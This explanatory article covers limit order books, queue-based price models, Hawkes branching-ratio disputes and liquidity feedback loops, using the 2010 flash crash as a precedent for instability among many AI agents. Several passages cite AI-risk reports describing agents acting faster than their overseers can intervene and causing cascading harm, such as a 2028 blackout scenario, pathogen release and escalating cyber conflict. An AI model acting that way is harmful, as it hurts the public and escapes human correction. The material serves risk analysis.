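# Order Books and Flash Crashes as a Precedent for Instability Among Many AI Agents

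## What are order books and flash crashes, and why compare AI agents with them?

An order book is an electronic list of traders' current offers to buy and sell. Computer programs post and cancel many of those offers faster than a person could read them. Prices in such a market sometimes collapse and recover within minutes, which traders call a flash crash. In the best-known case, on 6 May 2010, US share indices fell steeply and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour.

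Researchers who study AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions by themselves, often cite that afternoon as a warning. Electronic markets are the longest-studied example of many automated systems acting at once on something they share. The researchers worry that larger numbers of more capable systems, bargaining over prices or competing for computing power, could go wrong in a similar way outside stock exchanges. The comparison depends on details of how an order book works, so those come first.

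### The order book

An order book lets anyone post an offer to buy or sell. More than half of the world's financial markets use one to match buyers and sellers, according to *Limit order books*, a survey of the research by Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010). In the older arrangement, a handful of dealers published the prices at which they would buy and sell, and everyone else could only accept or refuse those prices.

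An order has a price, a quantity and a time of arrival. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell up to a set quantity at a stated price or better. It waits in the book until another order matches it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades at once at the best prices available. Gould and colleagues point out that there is no deep difference between the two. If someone offers to buy at a price that a waiting seller already accepts, the order trades immediately and people call it a market order, while a lower offer joins the book as a limit order. A limit order may get a better price but may never trade, and a trader who sends a market order gives up the better price for speed and certainty.

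Waiting offers to buy are bids, and waiting offers to sell are asks. The best bid is the highest price that any waiting buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price that any waiting seller will take. The gap between them is the spread:

spread = best ask − best bid

If the best bid is 10.00 and the best ask is 10.02, the spread is 0.02. Exchanges also set a tick, the smallest step allowed between two prices, such as one cent. Many orders therefore collect at the same few prices, and the exchange needs a rule for who trades first. Under the usual rule, called price-time priority, the order with the best price trades first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. Each price is in effect a queue, so a trader who cancels an order and later resubmits it at the same price goes to the back.

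Depth is the quantity waiting at or near the best prices. It is one part of liquidity, which is how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. Liquidity is hard to define formally, and Gould and colleagues use the economist Albert Kyle's three measures: how cheaply a trader can get in and out of a position, how large an order it takes to move the price, and how fast the price recovers from a shock that carried no information.

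Much of the depth in a typical book comes from market makers. A market maker keeps both bids and asks in the book and earns the spread, here two cents on each share bought at 10.00 and sold at 10.02. It risks holding shares when the price drops, or trading with someone who knows something it doesn't. Both risks grow when prices start to jump, so market makers have good reason to cancel their orders just when others most want to trade. Many market makers today are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold what they buy only briefly.

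### The same sale in a full book and a thin one

Suppose buyers are bidding for 300 shares at 10.00, 200 at 9.99, 100 at 9.95 and 300 at 9.80. Someone sends a market order to sell 550 shares. It uses up the bids at 10.00 and 9.99, and the last 50 shares sell at 9.95, half a percent below the first trade.

Now suppose that just before the order arrives, buyers cancel half of the bids at 10.00 and all of those at 9.99. The best bid is still 10.00, so anyone who watches only the best price sees no change. The same order to sell 550 shares now takes 150 at 10.00, 100 at 9.95, and all 300 at 9.80.

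| Bid price | Shares waiting, full book | Shares sold | Shares waiting after cancellations | Shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 9.99 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.95 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 9.80 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The last trade is now at 9.80, so the price has fallen by 20 cents instead of the earlier 5. The seller placed the same order but receives an average of 11 cents less per share, because other people withdrew bids for 350 shares. Those people sold nothing and need not have wanted the price to move. An order's effect on the price depends on what others have withdrawn as well as on the order's own size.

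### Flash crashes and positive feedback

A flash crash is a fast, deep fall in price that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, defines the term more narrowly, requiring recovery within minutes. The rebound distinguishes a flash crash from an ordinary crash. If a share price falls because the company's prospects have worsened, there is no reason to expect it to recover the same afternoon. A quick recovery suggests that sell orders temporarily exceeded the waiting bids. In the example above, the price could return to 10.00 as soon as the buyers who cancelled came back, but the person who sold at 9.80 would still have lost money.

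A single sale into a thin order book causes only a dip. The price keeps falling only if the dip triggers more selling or cancelling, which requires a feedback loop. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, define a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input. The loop can dampen a change, as when bargain hunters see the price at 9.80 and buy. In positive feedback, the response pushes the change further in the same direction.

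A case from outside finance shows the arithmetic better than a stock market can, because it had only two participants. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, describe two booksellers on Amazon who in 2011 each let a program set the price of the same biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. The first seller's program charged 0.9963 times the other's price, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program charged 1.270589 times the first's. A possible reason is that this seller had no copy, and planned to buy the cheaper one if an order came in and pass it on at a profit. Both rules make sense alone. Run together once a day, they multiplied the price each day by

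0.9963 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.266

The price grew by about 27% a day, doubling roughly every three days, and reached $23,698,655.93. If the product of the two multipliers had been less than 1, the same programs would have driven the price towards zero. Each seller had chosen only one multiplier, but whether the price rose or fell depended on the product of both.

### What counts as an AI agent

Those pricing programs were agents only in a limited sense. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term only for systems that repeatedly plan how to make progress on a task, act with whatever tools are available, and observe the result. A language model does the planning, and the software around it turns the model's text into actions, such as a payment or a message, and feeds the outcome back as new text. A chatbot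 that answers one question and stops is not an agent under this definition.

Reid and colleagues grant that chess engines and self-driving cars also have loops of this kind. High-frequency trading programs have them too. Agents built on language models can do a wider range of tasks, and a single system can both write code and negotiate a refund. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict and arms control, Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues write that these agents are also harder to predict than older autonomous systems. The older systems followed a known set of rules, while the current kind can respond differently to the same input.

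### Who makes the comparison

Hammond and colleagues use the 2010 crash as their leading example of what they call destabilising dynamics. They stress that competition pushes firms to deploy programs that act much faster than the people who supervise them, which leaves little time to step in when something goes wrong. In a footnote, they add that if many agents read the same signals and follow similar strategies, the agents will all try to sell (or buy) together. The problem could get much worse if a handful of AI models are making the decisions behind a vast number of agents that look unrelated.

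In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call the crash a "critical cautionary tale". They expect personal assistants to negotiate with each other for their users at increasing speed, and call this high-frequency negotiation, after high-frequency trading. They fear that a crash in a market of such agents would spread to the ordinary economy unless barriers separated the two.

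The SIPRI essay applies the precedent to security, citing the 2010 crash as a case where interaction between automated systems ended in catastrophe. In one of its scenarios, agents running an experiment with dangerous pathogens fail to coordinate on safety standards and release the pathogens. In another, two states' cyber agents, one attacking and one defending, each learn that aggression works, and the conflict escalates.

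*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay published on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website in November 2025, opens with an imagined disaster in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a big internet provider. Its customers' agents rent servers at other cloud firms, whose own agents classify the surge of requests as a possible attack and lock new customers out. Companies that own servers switch to them, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Driverless cars pull over and block ambulances. Millions of small investors' agents trade on the turmoil until the authorities shut every market. The essay compares this to a flash crash that could spread through every networked system in the world, with each agent doing exactly what its owner intended.

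*Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech by Breeden (2026), gives a milder warning that trading agents which respond alike to the same trigger could amplify price swings in a crisis. She added that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that a slow transition to AI does not protect against sudden failure, since markets took years to hand trading over to machines and then collapsed in minutes.

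These writers give different accounts of what caused the crash of 6 May 2010. Tomašev and colleagues write that trading algorithms are thought to have triggered it. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found the algorithms did not cause the crash but made it worse. Chiodo and Müller partly blame a trader who placed large orders that he meant to cancel. What the crash is a precedent for depends a good deal on which account is right.

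### Two claims in one comparison

The comparison bundles together two claims that could come apart.

One claim is that interaction can cause harm that no agent or owner intended. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that agents can each be aligned, meaning that they act on human values, without being aligned as a collective. The SIPRI paper makes the same point and criticizes AI companies for mostly testing their own agents in isolation. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of agents. As Chiodo and Müller note, N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 pairs for 20 agents and nearly half a million for 1,000. The claim is not specific to markets. It also applies to the Amazon booksellers, who had no order book, depth or bids to cancel.

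The other claim is that the mechanism of a market crash will itself recur elsewhere, which requires much more to be true. Many agents must be able to read some shared state, as traders read a price. Each agent's action must change that state, and the usual response to the change must push it further in the same direction, faster than people can intervene. Reid and colleagues describe the general form, in which many agents act independently on signals and each action becomes part of the signal that the next agent reads. The 2028 story maps fairly closely onto an order book. Spare server capacity corresponds to the waiting bids, and a cloud firm that locks out new customers is like a buyer who cancels a bid just as the sell order arrives.

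Some writers move between the two claims without saying so. Chiodo and Müller foresee "Algorithmic Flash Crashes" in power grids, traffic, logistics and online platforms, but they use "crash" for any unintended feedback loop, whatever its mechanism. In one of their examples, which barely involves a loop, several electricity companies each work out that 2 a.m. is the quietest time to switch on their customers' appliances, so all the appliances come on at once. This interaction would be harmful and might well black out a region, but it could happen without any price falling or anyone withdrawing anything.

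If interactions between agents can cause unintended harm, that is a reason to test agents together as well as one at a time. Borrowing specific tools from markets also requires reason to think that a system of agents fails the way an order book does. These tools include a measure of depth that gives early warning and a circuit breaker (a rule that pauses or limits trading when prices move too far too fast).

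## How do queues of orders move a price?

Each price in an order book has its own queue of orders. Limit orders lengthen the queue, and market orders and cancellations shorten it. When the queue at the best bid or the best ask runs out, the price moves.

Suppose an order book has bids for 300 shares at 10.00 and offers of 100 shares at 10.01. The tick is 0.01, so nobody can post an order between those prices. The best ask can rise only after the offers for all 100 shares have been filled or cancelled. It is then 10.02, or higher if nobody is selling at 10.02. If a buyer then posts a bid at 10.01, the best bid also rises by a tick.

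If the spread is wider than one tick, a trader can also move the price by posting a better offer inside it. Most research on queues therefore uses heavily traded, low-priced shares, for which a one-cent tick is relatively large and the spread rarely exceeds it. *Order book dynamics in liquid markets* (Cont and de Larrard, 2012) found a one-tick spread in 98.8% of observations of Citigroup shares on 26 June 2008. When the spread on a large US company's shares did widen, new orders usually brought it back to one tick within a few milliseconds.

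### Orders that arrive at random

In 2010 Rama Cont, Sasha Stoikov and Rishi Talreja published a model of the order book that leaves out traders' reasoning. Limit orders, market orders and cancellations arrive as independent Poisson processes, so an arrival is equally likely in any millisecond, however long ago the last one came. Limit orders arrive at different rates at different prices, and a queue twice as long loses orders to cancellation twice as fast. The model gives the probability that the next price move will be up, given the orders now waiting.

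Cont and de Larrard (2011), in *Price dynamics in a Markovian limit order market*, simplified the order book to two queues, the best bid and the best ask, with all orders the same size. Each queue gains an order at rate λ and loses one at rate μ + θ, where μ is the rate of market orders and θ the rate of cancellations. When a queue empties, the price moves by one tick and both queues restart at random lengths, which represent the rest of the book. μ and θ affect the price only through their sum, because a cancellation shortens a queue as much as a trade does.

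On the day in 2008 that they studied, Citigroup's queues gained about 2,204 batches of 100 shares a second and lost about 2,331, so arrivals and departures nearly balanced. If they balance exactly, four events are equally likely to come next: the bid queue gains or loses an order, or the ask queue does. Write P(b, a) for the chance that the next price move is up when b orders wait at the bid and a at the ask. It has to equal the average of the chances after each of the four events:

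P(b, a) = ¼ [P(b+1, a) + P(b−1, a) + P(b, a+1) + P(b, a−1)]

The chance that the next price move is upward is 1 once the ask queue is empty and 0 once the bid queue is empty. Cont and de Larrard derived an exact formula for this chance, which gives 0.79 when there are three orders at the bid and one at the ask. The formula does not depend on the rate λ, so busier trading brings the next move sooner without changing the chance that it is upward.

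They checked the formula against every price change in Citigroup that day and found good agreement, but this covers only one stock on one day. Exact balance implies that the average wait for the next price move is infinite. Citigroup's price changed 12,499 times, so balance can only be an approximation.

### The chance that the next move is up

Real orders differ in size and come in bursts. In the 2012 paper, Cont and de Larrard showed that over periods much longer than the gap between orders, many of these details stop mattering. Thousands of small changes add up, and the two queue lengths wander like Brownian motion, the continuous random movement of a particle in a fluid. If the queues are independent, fluctuate equally and have no drift (no average tendency to grow or shrink), the result is short:

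P(up) = (2/π) · arctan(bid queue / ask queue)

For equal queues, arctan(1) is π/4 and the chance is 0.50. For the book with 300 shares bid and 100 offered, arctan(3) is about 1.249 and the chance is 0.80, close to the 0.79 from counting single orders.

The paper prints this special case with the fraction upside down, with the ask queue on top. That version would make a price more likely to rise when few people are waiting to buy. It also contradicts the paper's general formula and its condition that the price is certain to rise once the ask queue is empty.

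The general formula allows for a correlation ρ between changes in the two queues. A positive ρ means that they tend to grow and shrink together, and a negative ρ means that one tends to grow while the other shrinks. For queues that fluctuate equally,

P(up) = ½ + arctan(k · (bid − ask)/(bid + ask)) / (2 arctan k), where k = √((1+ρ)/(1−ρ))

| Bid queue to ask queue | ρ = −0.7 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
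| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Two extreme cases explain the pattern. If the queues always moved in step, the difference between them would stay constant, so the shorter one would always empty first. If every share that left one queue joined the other, the chance of a price rise would be the bid queue's fraction of the total, or 0.75 when the bid queue is three times as long as the ask queue.

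Cont and de Larrard give inconsistent values for ρ. Their estimates for three US shares, measured over 30 seconds, lie between −0.04 and 0.07, but elsewhere in the paper they say ρ is about −0.7 in practice. Using the lower value changes the three-to-one answer only from 0.80 to 0.76. The assumption of no drift looks more doubtful, because they estimate that Citigroup's ask queue shrank by an average of 2,467 orders over 30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4,457.

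Traders usually express the same information as queue imbalance, (bid − ask)/(bid + ask), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0.5 for the three-to-one book. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, regard it as well established that imbalance accounts for most of the book's short-term predictive power. They tested a simulated strategy that buys when imbalance exceeds 0.85, when the bid queue is more than twelve times the ask queue. The arctangent rule gives about a 95% chance that the price's next move from such a book is up. But the forecast covers only one tick, and everyone can see the same queues, so profiting from it depends on acting before other traders.

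### Depth and the size of price swings

The 2011 model also connects depth with volatility, which is how much the price typically swings. Cont and de Larrard derived that the variance of price changes is proportional to λ/D, where λ is the rate at which orders arrive and D is the average product of the two queue lengths just after a price move. If both queues are half as long and λ stays the same, D falls to a quarter and the typical swing doubles. They compared this with ten-minute price changes in Dow Jones index shares, again on 26 June 2008, and the swings grew roughly as the formula predicts.

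Queues that fill and empty at random, however, tend to reverse the last price move. Just after the price rises, the bid queue at the new price has only begun to form, while the ask queue consists of orders that were already waiting one tick higher. The bid queue is usually shorter, so the next move is more likely to be down. In the Citigroup data, the ask queue was at least as long as the bid queue after more than 70% of rises. After a fall, the ask queue is usually shorter, and the next move is more likely to be up. A long slide therefore requires traders to behave differently once the price has started to fall.

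### How long orders stay in the book

Traders cancel far more often than they trade. In *Latency and Liquidity Provision in a Limit Order Book*, Bonart and Gould (2016) examined every event at the best prices of five Nasdaq shares over six months of 2015. New limit orders made up 52 to 53% of the events, cancellations 44 to 46%, and market orders only 2 to 3%. Depending on the share, traders sent between 13 and 27 cancellations for every market order. Noble and colleagues found similar proportions in Pfizer shares between December 2023 and December 2025, with new orders and cancellations together making up about 97% of events and trades about 2%.

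These figures count events, but the size of each order also matters. The average market order in Microsoft was for 617 shares, while an average of 5,131 shares waited at the best prices. A typical trade could therefore empty a typical queue only after other trades or cancellations had shortened it.

Krause, Jungblut and Guhr (2021), in *Two Price Regimes in Limit Order Books*, reconstructed the order books of 96 Nasdaq shares for a week in March 2016 and found two regions in each. Orders are dense close to the best prices, in a band they call the liquidity cushion, which moves with the price. eBay's shares cost about $23.40, and their cushion was about 50 cents wide. Beyond the cushion, orders hardly ever change and there are many empty prices between them. Bids went down to one cent and offers up to $199,999.

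Orders near the price tend to be much shorter-lived than orders further out. On the day that Krause and colleagues describe in detail, 76% of eBay orders lasted less than ten seconds, and 17% disappeared within the millisecond in which they arrived. These brief orders added little volume to the book. Orders that lasted between ten seconds and ten minutes supplied almost all the volume near the price. Fewer than 1% of orders lasted longer than ten minutes, but they supplied nearly all the volume further out. Krause and colleagues suggest that some traders may place these distant orders to profit from flash crashes or to soften them.

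Depth near the price therefore exists only because traders renew it every few minutes or sooner. If they stopped, a book could still show a large total volume but have little of it where the next sale would land. If the price fell past the nearby orders before traders replaced them, it would reach a range where orders are sparse and an ordinary order can skip several empty prices at once. This makes the total number of waiting shares a poor early-warning measure.

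### Traders respond to the length of the queue

In *Simulating and analyzing order book data*, Huang, Lehalle and Rosenbaum (2013) replaced the assumption that orders arrive at fixed rates with a queue-reactive model, in which each rate depends on the queue's current length. They estimated the rates from data on two shares on the Paris exchange, France Telecom and Alcatel-Lucent, between January 2010 and March 2012.

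New limit orders arrived at the best price at nearly the same rate whatever the length of the queue, except that few traders wanted to be first in an empty one. A trader alone at a new price may well have misjudged it. One step behind the best price, traders posted more orders when the queue was short, probably to get an early place in case that price later became the best.

Cancellations rose with the length of the queue but levelled off once it reached around 25 average-sized orders. In the 2010 model by Cont, Stoikov and Talreja, they keep rising in proportion to the queue. Huang and colleagues think cancellations levelled off because traders with a good place in a long queue are reluctant to give it up.

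Market orders behaved differently. Their rate fell exponentially as the queue grew, so traders hurried to take the last shares in a short queue and waited when there were plenty. This is a small case of positive feedback, since a short queue attracts orders that make it shorter still. Buyers waiting at the bid also cancelled more often when few shares remained on offer in the opposite queue. Huang and colleagues suggest that many of them sent market orders instead because they expected the price to rise. Those orders would then use up the last of the offers and cause the expected rise.

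These responses are too weak to produce realistic price swings in the model. With no outside news, the simulated France Telecom price had a ten-minute volatility of at most 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 14 for the real price. The simulated price changed about as often as the real one but kept reversing. To raise the volatility, Huang and colleagues redrew the whole book at random after some price changes, as if news had arrived.

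Later work weakens the case that news causes most price movement. Noble and colleagues let order sizes vary, so that a single trade can clear a queue, and tracked the queues from the current best prices instead of from a fixed reference price. Their version of the model matched the average five-minute volatility of Pfizer shares without any news, but it still produced too few of the large price moves that matter for a crash.

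### Why a place near the front is valuable

Suppose 1,000 shares wait at a bid of 10.00. Under price-time priority, the first 100 will trade with the next seller, however small the sale. The last 100 will trade only after the other 900 have traded or been cancelled, when the queue is nearly empty and the price is about to drop to 9.99. The buyer at the back therefore tends to get the shares just before they lose value. The buyer at the front is protected by the 900 shares behind it and can watch that number for warning of a drop.

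*Dynamics of Order Positions and Related Queues in a Limit Order Book* (Guo, Ruan and Zhu, 2018) describes how an order advances through a queue. Each share sold to the queue moves the order forward by one share. A cancellation moves it forward only if the cancelled shares were ahead of it, and new orders don't affect its position because they join behind it. If 400 of the 1,000 shares in a queue are ahead of the order, a cancellation at a random place has a 40% chance of moving it forward. In practice the chance is probably lower because, as Huang and colleagues point out, traders near the back are more likely to cancel.

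Guo and colleagues also report an estimate by Moallemi and Yuan that a good position in the queue is worth about half the spread. That is a lot for a market maker, which earns only half the spread on each share it buys or sells, measured from the midpoint between the best prices. When a new price opens up, the first firm to post an order there gets the front of the queue, which Guo and colleagues give as one reason high-frequency traders spend so much on speed.

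Speed matters as much for leaving a queue as for joining it. A market maker that expects its queue to empty has to cancel its order before someone sells to it, and the others in the queue are trying to do the same. Noble and colleagues found that the most common gap between events was around 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), roughly the time an exchange needs to publish a change and receive the quickest possible reply. Trades that came after such a gap were even more concentrated than other trades at moments when one queue was almost empty.

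About a quarter of all events followed the previous one too quickly to be a reply to it. Many of these probably came from separate traders racing to respond to the same earlier signal, though some are coincidences. The public record omits every order that lost a race, so the real number of competitors must be higher than it shows. Noble and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Aquilina and colleagues that such races happen about once a minute in each share and account for roughly a fifth of trading volume. Some economists want to end these races with batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short time and then matches them all together.

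### What random arrivals leave out

In the models with fixed random arrivals, traders do not watch each other. Each event in a balanced queue is as likely to add an order as to remove one, so the chance that the next 20 events are all removals is about one in a million. If 20 firms follow the same signal and cancel when it changes, 20 removals in a row are not unusual.

Bonart and Gould observed such reactions in their data. Traders began cancelling their orders in a queue at least ten seconds before a market order hit it, presumably because they feared that the price was about to move against them. The market order was followed by a short pause while messages travelled, then by a burst of further cancellations in the same queue, which Bonart and Gould attribute to high-frequency traders. New orders refilled the queue only after this burst. Because of this refill, most large trades cause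 no lasting trouble, but for a moment after each trade, the depth falls by more than the trade removed.

The queue-reactive model captures some of this because its rates change with the queues, but it has no memory. *Order-book modelling and market making strategies* (2018), which tested the model on futures on a European share index, criticises it for treating identical books alike even when different events led to them. Noble and colleagues give the example of a queue of five orders. If it has shrunk from fifty, the traders still in it chose to stay while others left, and they may be less likely to cancel than five traders who have just arrived.

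Memory also matters when an investor splits a large purchase into many small orders. In real markets, the price rises quickly at first and then more slowly, and part of the rise reverses over the following minutes or hours. In the memoryless version of the simulator, the rise is proportional to the amount bought, and none of it reverses. Noble and colleagues fixed this by making sales more likely after a run of purchases, and purchases more likely after a run of sales. Because they added this negative feedback by hand, their simulator is well suited to testing ordinary trading strategies but poorly suited to looking for crashes.

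Cont and de Larrard proved that the arctangent rule holds beyond the models it came from, for a wide range of order flows, including some in which orders trigger further orders. Their proof assumes that the statistics of the flow stay the same over time. That may be reasonable for a quiet half-minute of trading in Citigroup, but not for an afternoon when market makers are leaving and each sale sets off more selling.

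## When does trading feed on itself?

Real orders come in clusters because one order gives other traders a reason to act. A model in which orders arrive at random at a fixed rate leaves this out. Earthquakes also cluster, and seismologists describe aftershocks with a model that the statistician Alan Hawkes published in 1971. Financial researchers now use the same model for orders.

### One event leads to others

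In a Hawkes model, every event raises the rate of further events for a while:

rate at time t = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, at which events arrive for outside reasons such as news. Each earlier event, at time tᵢ, adds an amount φ to the rate, and this addition fades. A common choice is φ(s) = nβe^(−βs), where s is the time since the event. It starts at nβ and fades over roughly 1/β seconds. Its total over all later time is n, the branching ratio, which is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

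Each triggered event can trigger others in turn. For n below 1, let T be the average size of the whole family that one outside event starts, counting the event itself. The outside event directly triggers n others on average, and each of those starts a family of the same average size, so

T = 1 + nT, which gives T = 1/(1 − n)

| Branching ratio n | Average events per outside event | Chance that an outside event triggers nothing |
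|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

Small differences in n matter a lot when n is close to 1. Families also vary widely in size. At n = 0.9, two in five outside events trigger nothing, so a few huge families must raise the average to 10. At n = 1, the average is infinite, although every family still dies out eventually. Above 1, a single event can start a family that never ends.

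The branching ratio is also the fraction of all events that other events triggered. If n is 0.8, one event in five has an outside cause and the rest are reactions.

### The dispute over the branching ratio

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, used the model to estimate how much of a market's movement comes from within the market. They examined about 24 million changes in the midpoint between the best bid and best ask for the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, from January 1998 to August 2010. They used the exponential form of φ and fitted the model separately in windows of 10 to 30 minutes.

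Their estimate of n was about 0.3 until mid-2000, climbed to 0.6 by autumn 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. At those values, an outside event would have led to an average of 1.4 price changes in 1998 and three to five a decade later. They linked the rise to the spread of algorithmic trading. Busier markets could not explain the rise, because the estimates were far lower when they kept each day's number of price changes but randomized their timing. They also hoped n could give early warning, since it reached 0.95 during the crash of 6 May 2010 but had not changed nine days earlier, when a cut in Greece's credit rating sent prices down.

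In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found n close to 1 throughout. They objected that a 30-minute window misses every reaction that takes longer. They fitted the model over two months at a time, with a φ that fades as a power law, slowly enough for an event to have some influence days later.

To explain the earlier result, they simulated markets in which n was always 1 but the fastest reactions became quicker each year. When they applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to the simulated data, it gave estimates of n that were below 1 and rose over the years. In their view, traders in 1998 reacted to each other just as much as in 2011, only more slowly.

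If n is exactly 1, the average rate of events, μ/(1 − n), can be finite only if μ is zero, meaning that no event has an outside cause. Hardiman and colleagues take this to mean that reactions vastly outnumber events caused by news.

Filimonov and Sornette replied with *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013). They simulated data with a known n, added flaws that real market data have, and fitted the model again.

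| Flaw in the simulated data or the fit | True n | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|
| A very long gap in place of 1% of the gaps between events | 0.7 | about 0.98 |
| A power law of slightly the wrong shape | about 0.8 | about 1 |
| Arrival in one-second bundles, with times treated as exact to the millisecond | 0 | about 0.86 |
| Periods with different rates of purely random events, joined together | 0 | about 1 |

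The flaw in the last row seems the hardest to avoid. The daily number of price changes in the E-mini varied by a factor of two to five within two months, and in the model, a sudden busy spell can only come from events triggering each other. On 18 September 2007, for example, trading surged because the US central bank cut interest rates further than investors expected. Filimonov and Sornette concluded that their own figure of 0.7 to 0.8 still held.

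Hardiman and Bouchaud then tried a method that needs no assumption about the shape of φ. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review by Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy, reports that it again gave a stable value near 1. The method compares the variance of the number of events in a long window with the mean, because in a Hawkes model

variance / mean = 1/(1 − n)²

A variance 100 times the mean implies n = 0.9. But busy and quiet spells in outside news also raise the variance, so this method is still open to the objection about mixed periods. Sornette and two other colleagues argued again in 2019 against values near 1.

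Both sides agree that most price changes in this contract are reactions to earlier ones. They disagree about whether an outside event leads to about four price changes or a hundred or more, and the data don't settle it. An estimate near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a market is about to crash.

Even if everyone agreed on the value of n, a high n would show only that activity leads to more activity, whereas a crash requires falls to lead to further falls. The version of the model in this dispute counts every price change alike, whatever its size or direction. A rise that follows a fall therefore adds to n just as a second fall does, and so do the many small orders into which one investor splits a large purchase.

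### When market makers withdraw

One way for this to happen is through the depth of the order book:

1. A sale moves the price further than usual.
2. Market makers suspect that the seller knows something they don't, so they cancel their bids or post them again at lower prices.
3. Depth near the price falls.
4. The next sale is no larger but moves the price further, which gives market makers another reason to withdraw.

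Whether this loop dies down or keeps growing depends on how strongly market makers respond. Suppose buy orders for 1,000 shares normally wait at each price, and someone sells 2,000 shares every few seconds. The first sale moves the price down 2 ticks. For each tick the price fell in the latest sale, market makers withhold a fixed percentage of the normal 1,000 shares at each price until the next sale.

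| Sale of 2,000 shares | Fall in ticks, 10% held back per tick | Depth afterwards | Fall in ticks, 20% held back per tick | Depth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 800 | 2.0 | 600 |
| Second | 2.5 | 750 | 3.3 | 333 |
| Third | 2.7 | 733 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2.7 | 727 | no bids | – |

At 10%, each sale costs somewhat more than the last until the cost levels off at about 2.8 ticks per sale. At 20%, no bids are left after three sales. The threshold is 12.5%, and it would be half that if each sale were twice as large.

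Even the 10% market is safe only from small shocks. If one unusually large order pushes the price down 7 ticks, 300 shares remain at each price. The next ordinary sale moves the price 6.7 ticks, the one after that moves it 6, and the market gradually recovers. If the large order pushes the price down 8 ticks, only 200 shares remain at each price, so the next ordinary sale moves it 10 ticks and market makers withdraw all their orders.

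Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2019), in *Endogenous Liquidity Crises*, looked for this loop in real order books. They used about 160 days of trading in futures on the EURO STOXX share index and three kinds of German government bond, from September 2016 to April 2017. For each contract, they measured the net flow of orders at the best prices (new limit orders minus cancellations and market orders).

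Net flow fell in the 50 seconds after a strong price trend over roughly a quarter of an hour, with a correlation of about −0.3 in the EURO STOXX contract. Upward and downward trends had nearly the same effect, and both sides of the book became thinner, as one would expect if market makers were reacting to danger in general. Trends had this effect in all four contracts, and volatility had a separate effect in three. The data come from ordinary months, so they show that the loop exists but not whether it is strong enough to empty a book.

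To find out what a stronger loop would do, Fosset and colleagues simulated a book in which orders arrive at random, no news ever comes, and the cancellation rate rises with the square of the recent price trend. Below a critical strength of this response, a very large book never emptied, while above it one side of the book always emptied eventually. The critical strength was lower when cancellations depended on a shorter stretch of past prices, so a book is more fragile when traders react only to the last few moments. The evidence for a sharp threshold comes from simulations, and they call the threshold a conjecture.

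A threshold explains why crashes are rare only if markets always sit just below it, or if the strength of the response varies and occasionally crosses it. Fosset and colleagues offer a third explanation, in which the response grows faster than the disturbance. Small disturbances then die out and only an unusually large one keeps growing, as with 7 and 8 ticks in the example. The average wait for a crisis can be extremely long, and a long calm does not make the next crisis any more or less likely. The ordinary branching ratio could be well below 1 in such a market, so a low reading in quiet times would not mean the market was safe.

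Trading can feed on itself without computers. Fosset and colleagues point out that on 28 May 1962, when the market makers were people, US shares had a crash similar in severity to the one in 2010.

### Forced selling and stop-loss orders

Market makers can choose whether to withdraw, but investors who have borrowed to buy shares are sometimes forced to sell. Suppose an investor puts up $12.50 and borrows $87.50 to buy shares worth $100. The leverage, L, is the value of the shares divided by the investor's own money, so L is 8 here. The lender sets a maintenance margin, m, of say 10%, and requires the investor's own money to stay above that fraction of the value of the shares.

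If the price falls by a fraction x, the investor's own money shrinks to 1/L − x for each dollar of shares originally bought, and the shares are worth 1 − x. Setting the first equal to m times the second gives the fall that forces the first sale:

x = (1/L − m)/(1 − m) = (0.125 − 0.10)/0.90 ≈ 2.8%

After a 4% fall, the shares are worth $96 and the investor has $8.50 left, enough to support only $85 of shares. The investor must sell $11 worth, about 11% of the holding. That sale lowers the price further, which can push other borrowers past their limits.

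A simulation in Jan Novotny's *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) suggests that this distance to the first forced sale matters more than leverage alone. With a leverage of 8 and a 10% margin, or a leverage of 10 and a 7.5% margin, prices can fall just under 3% before the first forced sale. In both cases, one side of the simulated book was empty about 39% of the time. Raising the required margin thus destabilises the market in the same way as borrowing more.

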